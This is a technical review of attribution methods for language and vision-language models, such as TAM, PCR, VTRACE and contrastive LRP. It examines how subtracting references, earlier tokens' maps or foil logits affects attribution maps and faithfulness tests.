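BERT has activations that barely change with the input. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified two outlier coordinates in BERT-base, 308 and 381. In a brief experiment, up to 95% of tokens from Wikipedia text had abnormally large values at these coordinates. AttCAT and Contrast-CAT score layer outputs that include them, so the constant part of their values can enter an AttCAT map. Subtracting a reference should remove most of it.

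The random-reference control suggests that removing input-invariant activations is not what improved the maps. Subtracting any reference text's activations cancels a constant activation, yet random references did no better than none. Their average AOPC was 0.519, against 0.526 for AttCAT, which uses no references. Random draws also include same-class texts, which make the maps worse, so they may have hidden a small benefit.

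Deletion scores are also poor at detecting constant activations that occur at nearly every token. If the gradients and attention weights are similar across tokens, such an activation adds about the same amount to each token's attribution score. The deletion test uses only the ranking of the tokens, which stays the same.

For the claim about class-irrelevant features, Han and colleagues offer plots of BERT's activations before and after the subtraction. Positive and negative texts overlap beforehand and separate much more clearly afterwards. Some of this separation follows from the procedure. Positive texts have negative references subtracted, and negative texts have positive ones. If the references are typical of their classes, with average activations $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the distance between the two groups becomes

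$$(\mu_+-\mu_-)-(\mu_--\mu_+)=2(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

which is twice the original distance. Subtracting one fixed average from all texts of a class would double this distance without removing any of the variation within the class.

Another test compared the token rankings for two different target classes. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.05 on all four sentiment datasets for both Contrast-CAT and AttCAT. AttCAT's rankings thus already depended strongly on the class, so this test gives no evidence that the contrast made rankings more class-specific.

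Llama-2 would be a better model for testing the effect of constant activations, because its start token has the same massive activations in every text and Contrast-CAT gives that token a score of exactly zero. The average gain was larger on Llama-2 than on BERT, but it includes the filter's effect. Comparing unfiltered Contrast-CAT with AttCAT after excluding the start token would show whether the references remove anything beyond that token's constant activations.

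## Subtracting what other tokens in the sequence share

Contrast-CAT takes its reference from other texts, whose words rarely align with those of the input. When a model captions an image, the reference can come from the caption itself. Each word of the caption has its own map of the same image patches, so one can subtract earlier words' maps from a later word's map without a second input.

Token Activation Map (TAM) subtracts the activations that a token's map shares with other tokens in the sequence, in models that take images and generate text. Li and colleagues designed it to remove interference from earlier words, such as activity over a plate in the map for "fork", rather than constant activations.

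### The raw map for each word

For a word $t$, TAM multiplies the final vector $x_p$ of each image patch $p$ by $w_t$, the unembedding vector that the model uses to compute the word's logit. It keeps only positive values:

$$A_t(p)=\max(0,\;x_p\cdot w_t)$$

The score is the logit the word would have if the model generated its next word at that patch. Li and colleagues point out that CAM, an older method for image classifiers, and its gradient-based version, Grad-CAM, both reduce to this formula in this setting.

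Unlike gradient×input scores, these scores do not measure contributions to the output. The model computes its next word from the last text token, and no later step uses the patches' final vectors. A high score means the patch's vector matches the word, not that the word depended on the patch. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that activation maps lack a direct causal link between input and output.

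Li and colleagues found that related words tend to have similar raw maps. The correlation between two words' textual relevance and the distance between their maps was −0.16 for random pairs and −0.359 for the most closely related pairs.

They attribute this overlap to the order of generation, but the formula suggests a different cause. A left-to-right model that receives the image before the text computes the patch vectors before it generates any text, so the raw map for "fork" is the same whether or not "plate" came first. The earlier words in the caption affect only what TAM subtracts. The overlap more likely arises because a patch's vector mixes information about several objects and because related words have similar unembedding vectors.

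### The interference map and its scale

For the word at position $i$, TAM estimates the interference as a weighted average of the raw maps of all prompt words and earlier answer words:

$$E_i=\frac{\sum_k r_{ik}A_k}{\sum_k r_{ik}}$$

The weight $r_{ik}$ is the textual relevance of earlier word $k$ to the current word $i$. TAM computes it like a raw map, taking the logit of word $i$ at the position of word $k$ and setting negative values to zero. Earlier words that are closely related to the current word therefore get the largest weights.

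TAM sets an earlier word's weight to zero if that word is identical to the current one. Otherwise, subtracting the map for the first "dog" in a caption could remove evidence for the second. The rule does not cover synonyms, so if a caption mentions a "dog" and later a "puppy", the map for "dog" may receive a large weight and remove evidence that belongs to both words.

TAM then multiplies the interference map by a scale $s$ and subtracts it. It chooses the scale that leaves the smallest sum of squared differences, which is

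$$s=\frac{A_i\cdot E_i}{E_i\cdot E_i}$$

Finally, it sets negative values to zero. The table uses invented numbers to show the result for an image with three patches: a plate, a table and a fork. The last two rows add a fourth, high-norm patch in a plain background.

| Case | Raw map for "fork" | Interference map | Scale | Remaining map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier words match only the plate and table | (10, 1, 6) | (10, 1, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 0, 6) |
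| Earlier words also match the fork | (10, 1, 6) | (10, 1, 3) | 1.08 | (0, 0, 2.75) |
| The fourth patch scores the same for all words | (10, 1, 6, 20) | (10, 1, 0, 20) | 1.00 | (0, 0, 6, 0) |
| The fourth patch scores higher for "fork" | (10, 1, 6, 20) | (10, 1, 0, 5) | 1.60 | (0, 0, 6, 12.0) |

In the first case, the plate is the highest-scoring patch in the raw map for "fork", but only the fork remains after the subtraction.

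In the second case, the fork patch is also real evidence for an earlier word, such as "cutlery". The scale is (100 + 1 + 18)/(100 + 1 + 9), or 1.08, and only 2.75 of the 6 survives. With a scale of exactly 1, 3 would have survived. The other 0.25 is lost because the overlap at the fork raises the fitted scale, just as further interference would. The subtraction cannot distinguish evidence that two words share from interference by one word with the other.

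TAM removes interference from context, but the last two cases show that it removes constants only when they resemble that interference. A constant activation at a patch adds the same amount to a given word's score in every image, but the amount can differ between words because each has its own unembedding vector. If the constant raises the current word's score and the interference map in the same proportion as the rest of the overlap, it cancels. If it raises the current word's score by proportionally more, most of it can remain and even exceed the real evidence.

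### Filtering out isolated peaks

Even after the subtraction, the maps contain scattered bright spots. Li and colleagues mention attention sinks, missing registers and features shared across classes as explanations from other work, but they treat the spots as noise to be filtered out.

Their rank Gaussian filter sorts the nine scores in a 3 × 3 window and computes a weighted average, in which the median gets the largest weight and scores further from it in rank get smaller weights. The weights spread more widely when the scores in the window vary more relative to their mean.

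If eight of the nine scores are 1 and the other is 20, the mean is 3.1 and the median is 1. The rank Gaussian filter, with weights scaled to sum to one, gives about 1.5, so it nearly removes a single high score. It may therefore remove constant activations at single patches that the subtraction misses, but it would also weaken real evidence from an object that fills only one patch.

### Measuring overlap for objects and function words

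Li and colleagues evaluated maps on images whose objects have pixel-level outlines. Their first measure, Obj-IoU, applies to words that name an outlined object. An automatic threshold selects the map's highlighted region, and the score is the area where this region overlaps the object, divided by the area that either covers. If a word consists of several tokens, only the best-scoring one counts.

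The second measure, Func-IoU, applies to words such as "the" and "and", which Li and colleagues assume refer to nothing visible. It is the share of the map below the average threshold for nouns in the same image, so an empty map scores 100%. They left out prepositions and numbers, which can describe location and quantity. They included pronouns, although "she" may well refer to a visible person.

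F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the object and function-word scores, so it stays low if either is low. A simple average would favor almost empty maps, which do very well on function words. Attention rollout, a method that combines attention weights across layers, scored 5.74% on objects and 96.5% on function words. A simple average would have put it ahead of TAM (51.1% against 47.9%), but its F1-IoU was only 10.83%.

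On Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, TAM's F1-IoU compares with that of the runner-up as follows.

| Dataset | Runner-up | TAM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Caption | 30.14% | 39.10% | 8.96 |
| GranDf | 28.01% | 30.83% | 2.82 |
| OpenPSG | 32.41% | 40.95% | 8.54 |

Across seven models from the Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 families, TAM improved on CAM by 5.45 to 11.01 points on COCO Caption. The function-word score rose much more than the object score, by an average of 16.47 points versus 4.98 on COCO Caption and 33.5 versus 3.32 on OpenPSG.

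The subtraction mostly affects function words. Without the filter, it raised Qwen2-VL-2B's function-word score on COCO Caption from 51.93% to 69.03%, but its object score only from 21.23% to 22.41%. The filter alone raised the object score to 24.82%, and the two together raised it to 27.37%. Removing noise with the filter therefore helped locate objects at least as much as removing interference with the subtraction.

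Li and colleagues also replaced their subtraction with feature surgery, which is designed to remove features that are redundant across classes. With the filter still in place, F1-IoU fell to 26.81%, below the 31.57% achieved with the filter alone. This suggests that what a word's map shares with the maps of earlier words differs from what the maps of all classes share.

Some published uses of TAM omit the subtraction. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which checks whether a model's stated reasoning is based on the image, describes TAM as a word's logits at the image positions, which is the raw map without the subtraction. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a study of models that follow directions through a scene, includes the subtraction.

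The subtraction can also affect comparisons between kinds of words. In descriptions of 1,000 paintings, *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* found that TAM maps for words naming objects had 30.3% of their total score in the highest-scoring tenth of patches, compared with 25.9% for words about mood. The comparison did not include raw maps, so part of this difference could come from which earlier words TAM subtracted.

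### Why the test was plausibility

The overlap metrics test plausibility, which is whether a map highlights what a person would mark. Li and colleagues decided against the usual test of faithfulness, which covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Covering part of an image can change the whole caption, so the word under study may disappear or appear in a different context, and its old and new probabilities can't then be compared. They also thought the test would take too much computation, because the model would have to run again for every word and every set of covered patches.

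A simple solution to the first problem is to keep the original caption fixed, cover part of the image, and measure the probability of the original word given the words before it. The word then cannot disappear, and the text before it stays the same.

Chen, Guo and colleagues used this approach in EAGLE, which searches for the image regions that do most to preserve or destroy a word's probability. In a test of whether the highest point of each map lay on the right object, EAGLE beat TAM by 36.42% with bounding boxes and 42.63% with exact outlines. But its search took roughly 3 to 13 minutes per image, depending on the model and task.

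Li and colleagues ran one check that they describe as causal. When they replaced a word's map with that of a random earlier word, the object score fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of TAM's. This shows that the maps are specific to their words, but not that the highlighted patches influenced the model's choice of word.

Methods that do trace contributions to the output can also get low plausibility scores. AttnLRP reached an F1-IoU of 16.69% on COCO Caption, compared with 30.14% for the raw map. A model may use an object's surroundings to recognise it, and a map that shows this correctly would overlap less with the object's outline.

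### Predictive context residualization

In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept TAM's raw maps and fitted scale but reversed its weights. Their predictive context residualization (PCR) gives the most weight to the earlier words least related to the current one. They reason that the maps of unrelated words are less likely to contain evidence for the current word.

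PCR measures how related two words are by comparing the model's 50 most likely vocabulary entries at each word's position. The rank-biased overlap $r_j$ of the two lists is high when the same entries appear near the top of both. PCR averages the earlier words' maps, weighting the map of word $j$ in proportion to $1-r_j$. It then fits the scale, subtracts the scaled average, sets negative values to zero and applies the rank Gaussian filter.

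Before the subtraction, the full method, ERCR, runs the model on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and averages the three maps for each word. The borders between patches fall in different places at each size, so the average depends less on how any one grid divides an object.

The table shows scores for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption, all with the filter.

| Weights for earlier maps | Image sizes | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
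|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 1 | 24.82% | 43.34% | 31.57% |
| Equal | 1 | 27.84% | 49.85% | 35.72% |
| TAM, favouring related words | 1 | 27.37% | 68.44% | 39.10% |
| PCR, favouring unrelated words | 1 | 27.07% | 91.43% | 41.78% |
| No subtraction | 3 | 25.81% | 63.21% | 36.65% |
| PCR, favouring unrelated words | 3 | 29.35% | 91.57% | 44.45% |

With one image size, PCR outperforms TAM only because of its higher function-word score. Its object score is slightly lower than TAM's, and equal weights give the highest object score. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PCR raised the function-word score from 66.22% to 85.15%, but the object score only from 27.81% to 28.04%.

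The three-patch example suggests why reversing the weights does little for objects. Suppose the words before "fork" are "plate", with the map (10, 1, 0), and "a", with the flat map (2, 2, 2). If the overlap in predictions with "fork" is 0.8 for "plate" and 0 for "a", PCR gives them weights of 1/6 and 5/6. The remaining map is (1.27, 0, 1.64). The plate still scores almost as high as the fork because PCR gives little weight to the map for "plate", which would have removed it.

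Function words benefit more because the average map of many unrelated words probably resembles another function word's map. Features shared by unrelated words' maps are also more likely to appear in the map of any word being explained. PCR should therefore remove more target-invariant relevance than TAM, including constants that raise the scores of most words, but it may leave more interference from closely related words. Liang and colleagues designed PCR to address interference from context and did not measure constants separately.

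Liang and colleagues measured how much of the score the subtraction removes. For object words, it removed 82.97% of the score outside the object's outline but kept only 42.28% of the score inside it, so the remaining map is more concentrated on the object. They acknowledge that the context map may contain useful evidence when two words refer to the same part of the image.

They also ran the faithfulness test that Li and colleagues had considered unsuitable, holding the caption fixed. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of each image and measured how far the log-probability of the original object word fell.

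| Model | CAM | TAM | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.164 | 0.758 | 1.043 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.188 | 0.968 | 1.260 |

TAM's maps are clearly more faithful than raw maps on the InternVL models, but only slightly more faithful on Qwen2-VL-2B, the model Li and colleagues use for most of their reported results. ERCR does best throughout. The comparison does not directly support PCR's choice of weights, because it does not separate the effect of PCR from that of averaging over image sizes, and it covers only object words, where PCR alone showed almost no advantage in overlap.

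### Special tokens as the reference

A reference made of ordinary words always risks removing shared evidence. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) instead uses special tokens, such as those that mark where the image begins and ends. Its method, PV-TAM, places the word of interest in the prompt and takes that word's attention to each image patch in the last layer. It then subtracts the average attention map of the two neighbouring special tokens.

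Special tokens name no object, so their maps should mostly contain attention that patches receive regardless of the word. PV-TAM therefore comes closer than TAM to targeting constant patterns such as attention sinks. It assumes that special tokens carry almost no meaning. Because it does not fit a scale, it also assumes that they share the word's structural bias at full strength. If the word attends less to a sink than the special tokens do, the subtraction removes too much there.

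On images with outlined object parts, PV-TAM placed 9.67% of its score inside the correct part, compared with 8.29% for TAM and 8.47% for CAM in their better settings. TAM did slightly worse than CAM, the raw map, on this task, where the model answered with a single word and there was no earlier caption to subtract. PV-TAM can also multiply its map by a mask from a background-removal program, and the mask alone would raise its share.

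### VTRACE and the average of each modality

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, which scores image patches and prompt words together and explains a whole response, including its intermediate reasoning. Its reference for a patch is the average over all input patches, and its reference for a prompt word is the average over all prompt words.

The method begins with what each token supplies through attention. In each head, let $f_i$ be the value vector of token $i$ after the output matrix has mapped it to the residual stream. VTRACE subtracts the average over the set $M$ of tokens from the same modality:

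$$\tilde f_i=f_i-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{r\in M}f_r$$

For each head, it then takes the dot product of $\tilde f_i$ with the receiving token's total attention update and multiplies it by the attention weight. It sums these products over heads, sets negative sums to zero, divides by the length of the update, and averages over layers. This gives a direct score from every token to every later one.

VTRACE's subtraction removes whatever all tokens of a modality have in common. If three patches supply 12, 11 and 10 in some direction, the subtraction leaves 1, 0 and −1. A constant at a single token, such as a sink or high-norm patch, mostly survives. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the image has 176 patches, so a constant at one of them would lose only 1/176 of its size. The subtraction also removes real evidence that is the same everywhere, such as the colour of an image that shows only blue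 sky.

VTRACE does not remove interference from context. Where TAM subtracts what a word shares with earlier words, VTRACE adds up the influence that reaches it through them. Suppose a patch has a direct score of 0.02 for the answer and 0.1 for the earlier word "badge", which has a score of 0.5 for the answer. The path through "badge" adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the patch's total is 0.07. With the direct scores in a matrix $\hat W$, normalised by its largest entry, VTRACE computes the sum over all paths at once:

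$$R=\hat W+\hat W^2+\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

The series is finite because influence only runs forward through the sequence. In one example, a police officer's cap is important to the answer, but its patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct score. It rose to 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed only the strongest path and to 2nd when they added all paths.

To turn $R$ into one score per token, VTRACE multiplies a token's total influence on the explained words by one plus the influence it receives from earlier tokens. Finally, it puts image and text scores on a common scale. It masks the image, then the prompt text, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls each time. It uses these three values to estimate how much each modality contributed, and rescales all image scores by the same factor to match, so the ranking of the image patches does not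 change.

Yuan and colleagues tested faithfulness on six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, holding the response fixed. They removed tokens in order of score, or restored them in that order to a fully masked input, and measured the area under the curve of the response's probability. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE improved on the best baseline by 7.1% for restoring tokens and 18.0% for removing them. The baselines included AttnLRP but not TAM or PCR.

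Little of this improvement comes from the subtraction, as the ablation shows. "Restored" and "removed" refer to the two versions of the test.

| Version of VTRACE | Image only, restored (higher is better) | Image only, removed (lower is better) | Image and text, restored (higher is better) | Image and text, removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
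| Without subtracting the average | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Leaving out the average changed every score by only 0.006 to 0.013, compared with 0.035 to 0.140 for leaving out the indirect paths. The small effect does not show that constants are harmless in these maps, because the average over a modality barely affects the constants at single tokens.

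## Comparing two possible outputs

A classifier that labels a review negative also computes a "positive" logit from the same activations. Another output of the same run can therefore serve as the reference, without a second text or other tokens. Logit-difference attribution uses one logit minus the other as its target, so the scores estimate what contributed to the difference between the two outputs.

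Let $\ell_t$ be the logit of the output under study and $\ell_f$ that of the alternative, which researchers call the foil. Their difference determines the odds between the two outputs:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_f}=\ell_t-\ell_f$$

Raising every logit by 10 would change no probability, but it would add 10 to the value that a single-logit map explains. A map of the difference between two logits would stay the same.

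The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so for gradient×input

$$R(\ell_t-\ell_f)=R(\ell_t)-R(\ell_f)$$

This also holds for AttnLRP and for LRP with fixed attention weights, because their modified gradients depend on the activations and not on the target. One backward pass from the difference between the two outputs gives the same map as running a pass for each output and subtracting the results. The subtraction removes only what the two outputs share.

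In the three-token example, suppose each token adds $0.04\,C-0.5\,S$ to the "positive" logit.

| Token | "Negative" | "Positive" | Difference | Difference, with "film good" as second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| "film" | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| "slow" | 2.05 | −0.96 | 3.01 | 3.00 |

The start token's share falls from 69% to 24%. Some of it remains because $C$ raises the "negative" logit slightly more than the "positive" one. If $C$ lowered the "positive" logit instead, the comparison would raise the start token's score.

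The last column also subtracts the activations of "film good", which leaves "slow" with 99% of the score. The paired RelP experiments on subject-verb agreement combined the two contrasts this way.

### Words and classes as alternatives

Yin and Neubig introduced logit differences for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* to separate the reasons behind a prediction, not to remove constant activations. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient×input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. A map of the logit difference between "barking" and "crying" highlights "dog", while a map of the difference between "barking" and "walking" highlights "stop".

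Yin and Neubig tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A good map should give a high score to "teenagers", which determines the correct pronoun. Contrastive maps did better overall, while ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The advantage of contrastive maps was usually larger when the decisive word was further from the predicted word.

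They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with gradient×input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, contrastive maps raised accuracy only to 52.3%, close to chance.

Both the target and the backward rule affect the quality of a contrastive map. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) found that ALTI-Logit maps of logit differences matched the linguistic evidence better than contrastive versions of gradient-based and erasure methods.

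In classifiers with few classes, the contrast may change the map very little. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and contrastive maps on four text datasets. On the two sentiment datasets, the correlation between ordinary and contrastive LRP maps was above 0.99. The paper suggests that with two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. If $\ell_f\approx-\ell_t$, the difference map is about twice the ordinary one, and a constant activation keeps its full share of the attribution.

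Eberle and colleagues also had people mark the words in 100 short biographies that explained the person's medical occupation. They marked about eight words when asked why someone was, for example, a nurse, and four when asked why someone was a nurse rather than a physician. Yet ordinary and contrastive LRP maps agreed about equally well with both sets of markings. The scores for all occupations combined differed by at most 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

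This comparison used only each map's top few words, so it could miss smaller changes. The results probably also differ from the GPT-2 results because this classifier had fewer possible outputs. It chose among five occupations, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of which share the same grammatical evidence.

### Contrastive LRP

The idea of subtracting one output's map from another's is older in image models. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP maps for different classes were almost identical in three convolutional networks. For an image of a zebra and an elephant, both classes' maps showed both animals. Their contrastive LRP computes

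$$R_{\text{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}})$$

where $R$ is the map for the target class and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is a map for its opposite. In one version, $R_{\text{dual}}$ starts from the same score as $R$ but spreads it evenly over all other classes. In the other, it starts from the target class with its final weights negated. The resulting maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each showed only the right animal.

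Gu and colleagues then replaced a small patch at each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured the average drop in the correct class's activation across 50,000 images.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

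The contrast helped on both networks, but much less on VGG16. Guided backpropagation did best there, even though Gu and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps do not distinguish classes. A large fall is therefore weak evidence that a map is specific to its class.

Spreading the negative score evenly can also remove real evidence. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) gives a small example in which penalties from two other classes reduce an important hidden unit's relevance to zero, so the wrong input receives the relevance. The paper's alternative starts from the gradient of the softmax, so likely classes receive larger penalties than unlikely ones.

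### When every target produces the same map

Gu and colleagues attributed the identical maps to the pattern of active units, which is the same whichever class one explains. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced them instead to the backward rule. Gu and colleagues had used the $z^+$ rule, which shares relevance only among positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z$ without negative entries, so the map for a target with starting vector $v$ is

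$$R=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v$$

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}$. The map becomes $(\gamma^{\mathsf T}v)\,c$. The target affects only the number in brackets, which scales the map, while the pattern $c$ is the same for every target.

Attribution maps for two classes can become nearly identical after relevance passes back through a few layers. Suppose a network has two inputs, and each layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance straight back and 40% to the other unit. If one class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), their maps are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After five layers, they are (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016).

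Subtracting these maps leaves 0.00032 at one input and −0.00032 at the other. A heatmap scaled to its highest score would still show this difference at full intensity. Once the maps have converged completely, subtracting them gives zero if their totals are equal and the pattern $c$ again if they are not. Subtraction therefore cannot restore class information that the backward pass has lost.

Subtracting one map from another may only reveal the next common pattern, even before the maps have fully converged. If every layer used the same matrix, the differences between maps would usually also converge towards that matrix's second-strongest pattern. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP does not solve the underlying problem. In their VGG-16 example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371 in total after scaling.

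Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class and a random class in several convolutional networks. The similarity was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Gradient×input, LRP with signed contributions, and DeepLIFT do not converge. DeepLIFT did converge when they changed it so that positive and negative relevance no longer mixed.

AttnLRP passes on negative relevance, so the proof does not apply to it. For rules that do converge, a fix has to change the backward pass. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) attributes class-insensitive maps to "saliency bias", the tendency of strong activations to hide evidence for other classes. Its method reduces the influence of these activations at each layer instead of only subtracting a map at the end.

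### Centring over all classes

Choosing a single foil can be arbitrary when there are many classes. Class centring subtracts the average map over all $K$ classes instead:

$$\tilde R_t=R_t-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}R_c$$

With two classes, subtracting the mean logit over all classes gives half the logit difference, so each token's share of the relevance is the same under both methods. With more classes, the subtraction removes the average relevance across classes but may leave evidence that only some of them share. In the "barking" example, most of the vocabulary does not end in "-ing", so much of the score for "from" would probably remain.

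*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) centres the relevance of hidden units in a convolutional network that predicts DNA activity in different cell types. Some DNA patterns are active in all cell types and do little to distinguish them. Centring targets this shared relevance, but this application does not test whether it would remove constant activations in a transformer.

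CLIP Surgery uses a weighted form of centring. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, developed it for CLIP, which matches images with text labels. Its feature surgery is the method that did poorly as a replacement for TAM's subtraction. If $x_p$ is the vector for image patch $p$ and $w_t$ the vector for label $t$, the corrected score is

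$$S_t(p)=x_p\cdot w_t-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}u_c\,(x_p\cdot w_c)$$

The weight $u_c$ is larger for labels that match the whole image well, because these labels tend to cause false activations in other labels' maps. Every label loses the same amount at a given patch, so the ranking of labels there does not change, but the ranking of patches for a given label can change, which changes that label's map.

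The subtraction is based on an experiment in which CLIP's map for an empty string closely resembled the noise in its maps for real labels. This suggests that the noise does not depend on the label. When there is only one label, there is no average to subtract, so CLIP Surgery uses the empty string's map as the reference. Li, Wang and colleagues looked for features shared across labels but did not test whether the same activations stay constant across images.

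The subtraction accounts for only a small part of CLIP Surgery's improvement. On one dataset, the average score inside an object minus the score outside it was −16.73 percentage points for the original map. Replacing CLIP's attention with a comparison of value vectors and bypassing its feed-forward layers raised this to 31.15, and the subtraction added another 3.17. The final map therefore partly describes a modified network, and it may match people's expectations without explaining what CLIP itself computed.

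### Explaining real failures of language models

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP on logit differences to study why language models choose a wrong token over a correct one. They examined failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, but could find a suitable pair of tokens for only a minority of these failures.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
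| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the foil had to correct the answer. Tan and colleagues also required a logit difference above 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

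Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they found no foil that corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, the most common obstacle was finding the first wrong token. The maps seem less sensitive to the exact foil. In 12 cases with three alternative foils each, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the wrong answer stayed the same.

#### The start token's share

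Contrasting the outputs did not remove the effect of attention sinks. Tan and colleagues report that the start token and other special tokens often still received disproportionately high relevance. They exclude these tokens when scaling a heatmap's colours, so the published maps reflect both the contrast and this exclusion.

For 23 failures that the heatmaps did not explain, they also divided the relevance of the final token's state in each layer into a part from the start token, a part from all other earlier tokens, and a remainder they call self-bias. The ratio of the start token's part to the other two combined rose from about 0.15 in early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 in later ones. In one MATH example, the start token was the most prominent source of the preference for the wrong answer, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little.

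These figures are rough. The self-bias part is what remains after the other two, so it may include weak connections that the analysis discarded and information that reached the final token in earlier layers. The three parts should also add up to the total, but in a published MATH example they add up to 0.219 while the total is 0.693.

#### Where the maps helped

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone explained most of the usable failures. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In one example, the instructions forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

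Tan and colleagues could explain other failures only by tracing relevance from layer to layer, and many MATH failures remained unexplained even then. In one, the model had to continue the approximation $(1.0175)^{20}\approx1.4$ and preferred the digit 0 to 1. A map of input tokens cannot show where the calculation went wrong, and they suggest that finding the error would require tracing individual neurons.

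Whether a map explains a failure is partly a matter of judgment. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Agreement on EvalPlus later rose to 88%.

A masking test on 60 failures gives more objective evidence. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with fixed attention weights and 3.7 with plain gradients. However, they did not compare against single-logit maps or masking random tokens, so the test does not measure what the contrast adds. It also does not show whether the model then chose the right token.

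#### Larger models and later training

On the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B failed, the 1.7B and 4B models usually preferred the correct token. Relevance from the instructions slightly favoured the wrong token in the 0.6B model but clearly opposed it in the larger models. Some change is unavoidable because the relevance scores roughly follow the logit difference they explain, so the comparison is useful for showing where in the prompt the relevance changed.

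Tan and colleagues also tracked failures of Olmo-3-7B-Think from early in its fine-tuning on example answers. The largest change in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mostly from the task description and the answer so far. Later preference training shifted relevance further towards the correct tokens, while reinforcement learning changed it less.

They selected these cases because the early checkpoint had failed on them, so some gains would be likely even if the model had not improved overall. Tracking cases that the early checkpoint answered correctly would show how much of the change is due to this selection.

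## Testing a cleaned map by removing parts of the input

Tan and colleagues masked high-scoring tokens until the model changed its preference. Most tests of faithfulness similarly rank the tokens by score, remove some, and measure how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens first should change the output a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens first should change it little.

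Let $p_0$ be the probability of the predicted output for the full text and $p_k$ its probability after the $k$-th of $K$ removals, for example of 10%, 20% and 30% of the tokens. AOPC and log-odds, the two measures in the tests of Contrast-CAT, are

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_0-p_k)\qquad\qquad \text{log-odds}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{p_k}{p_0}$$

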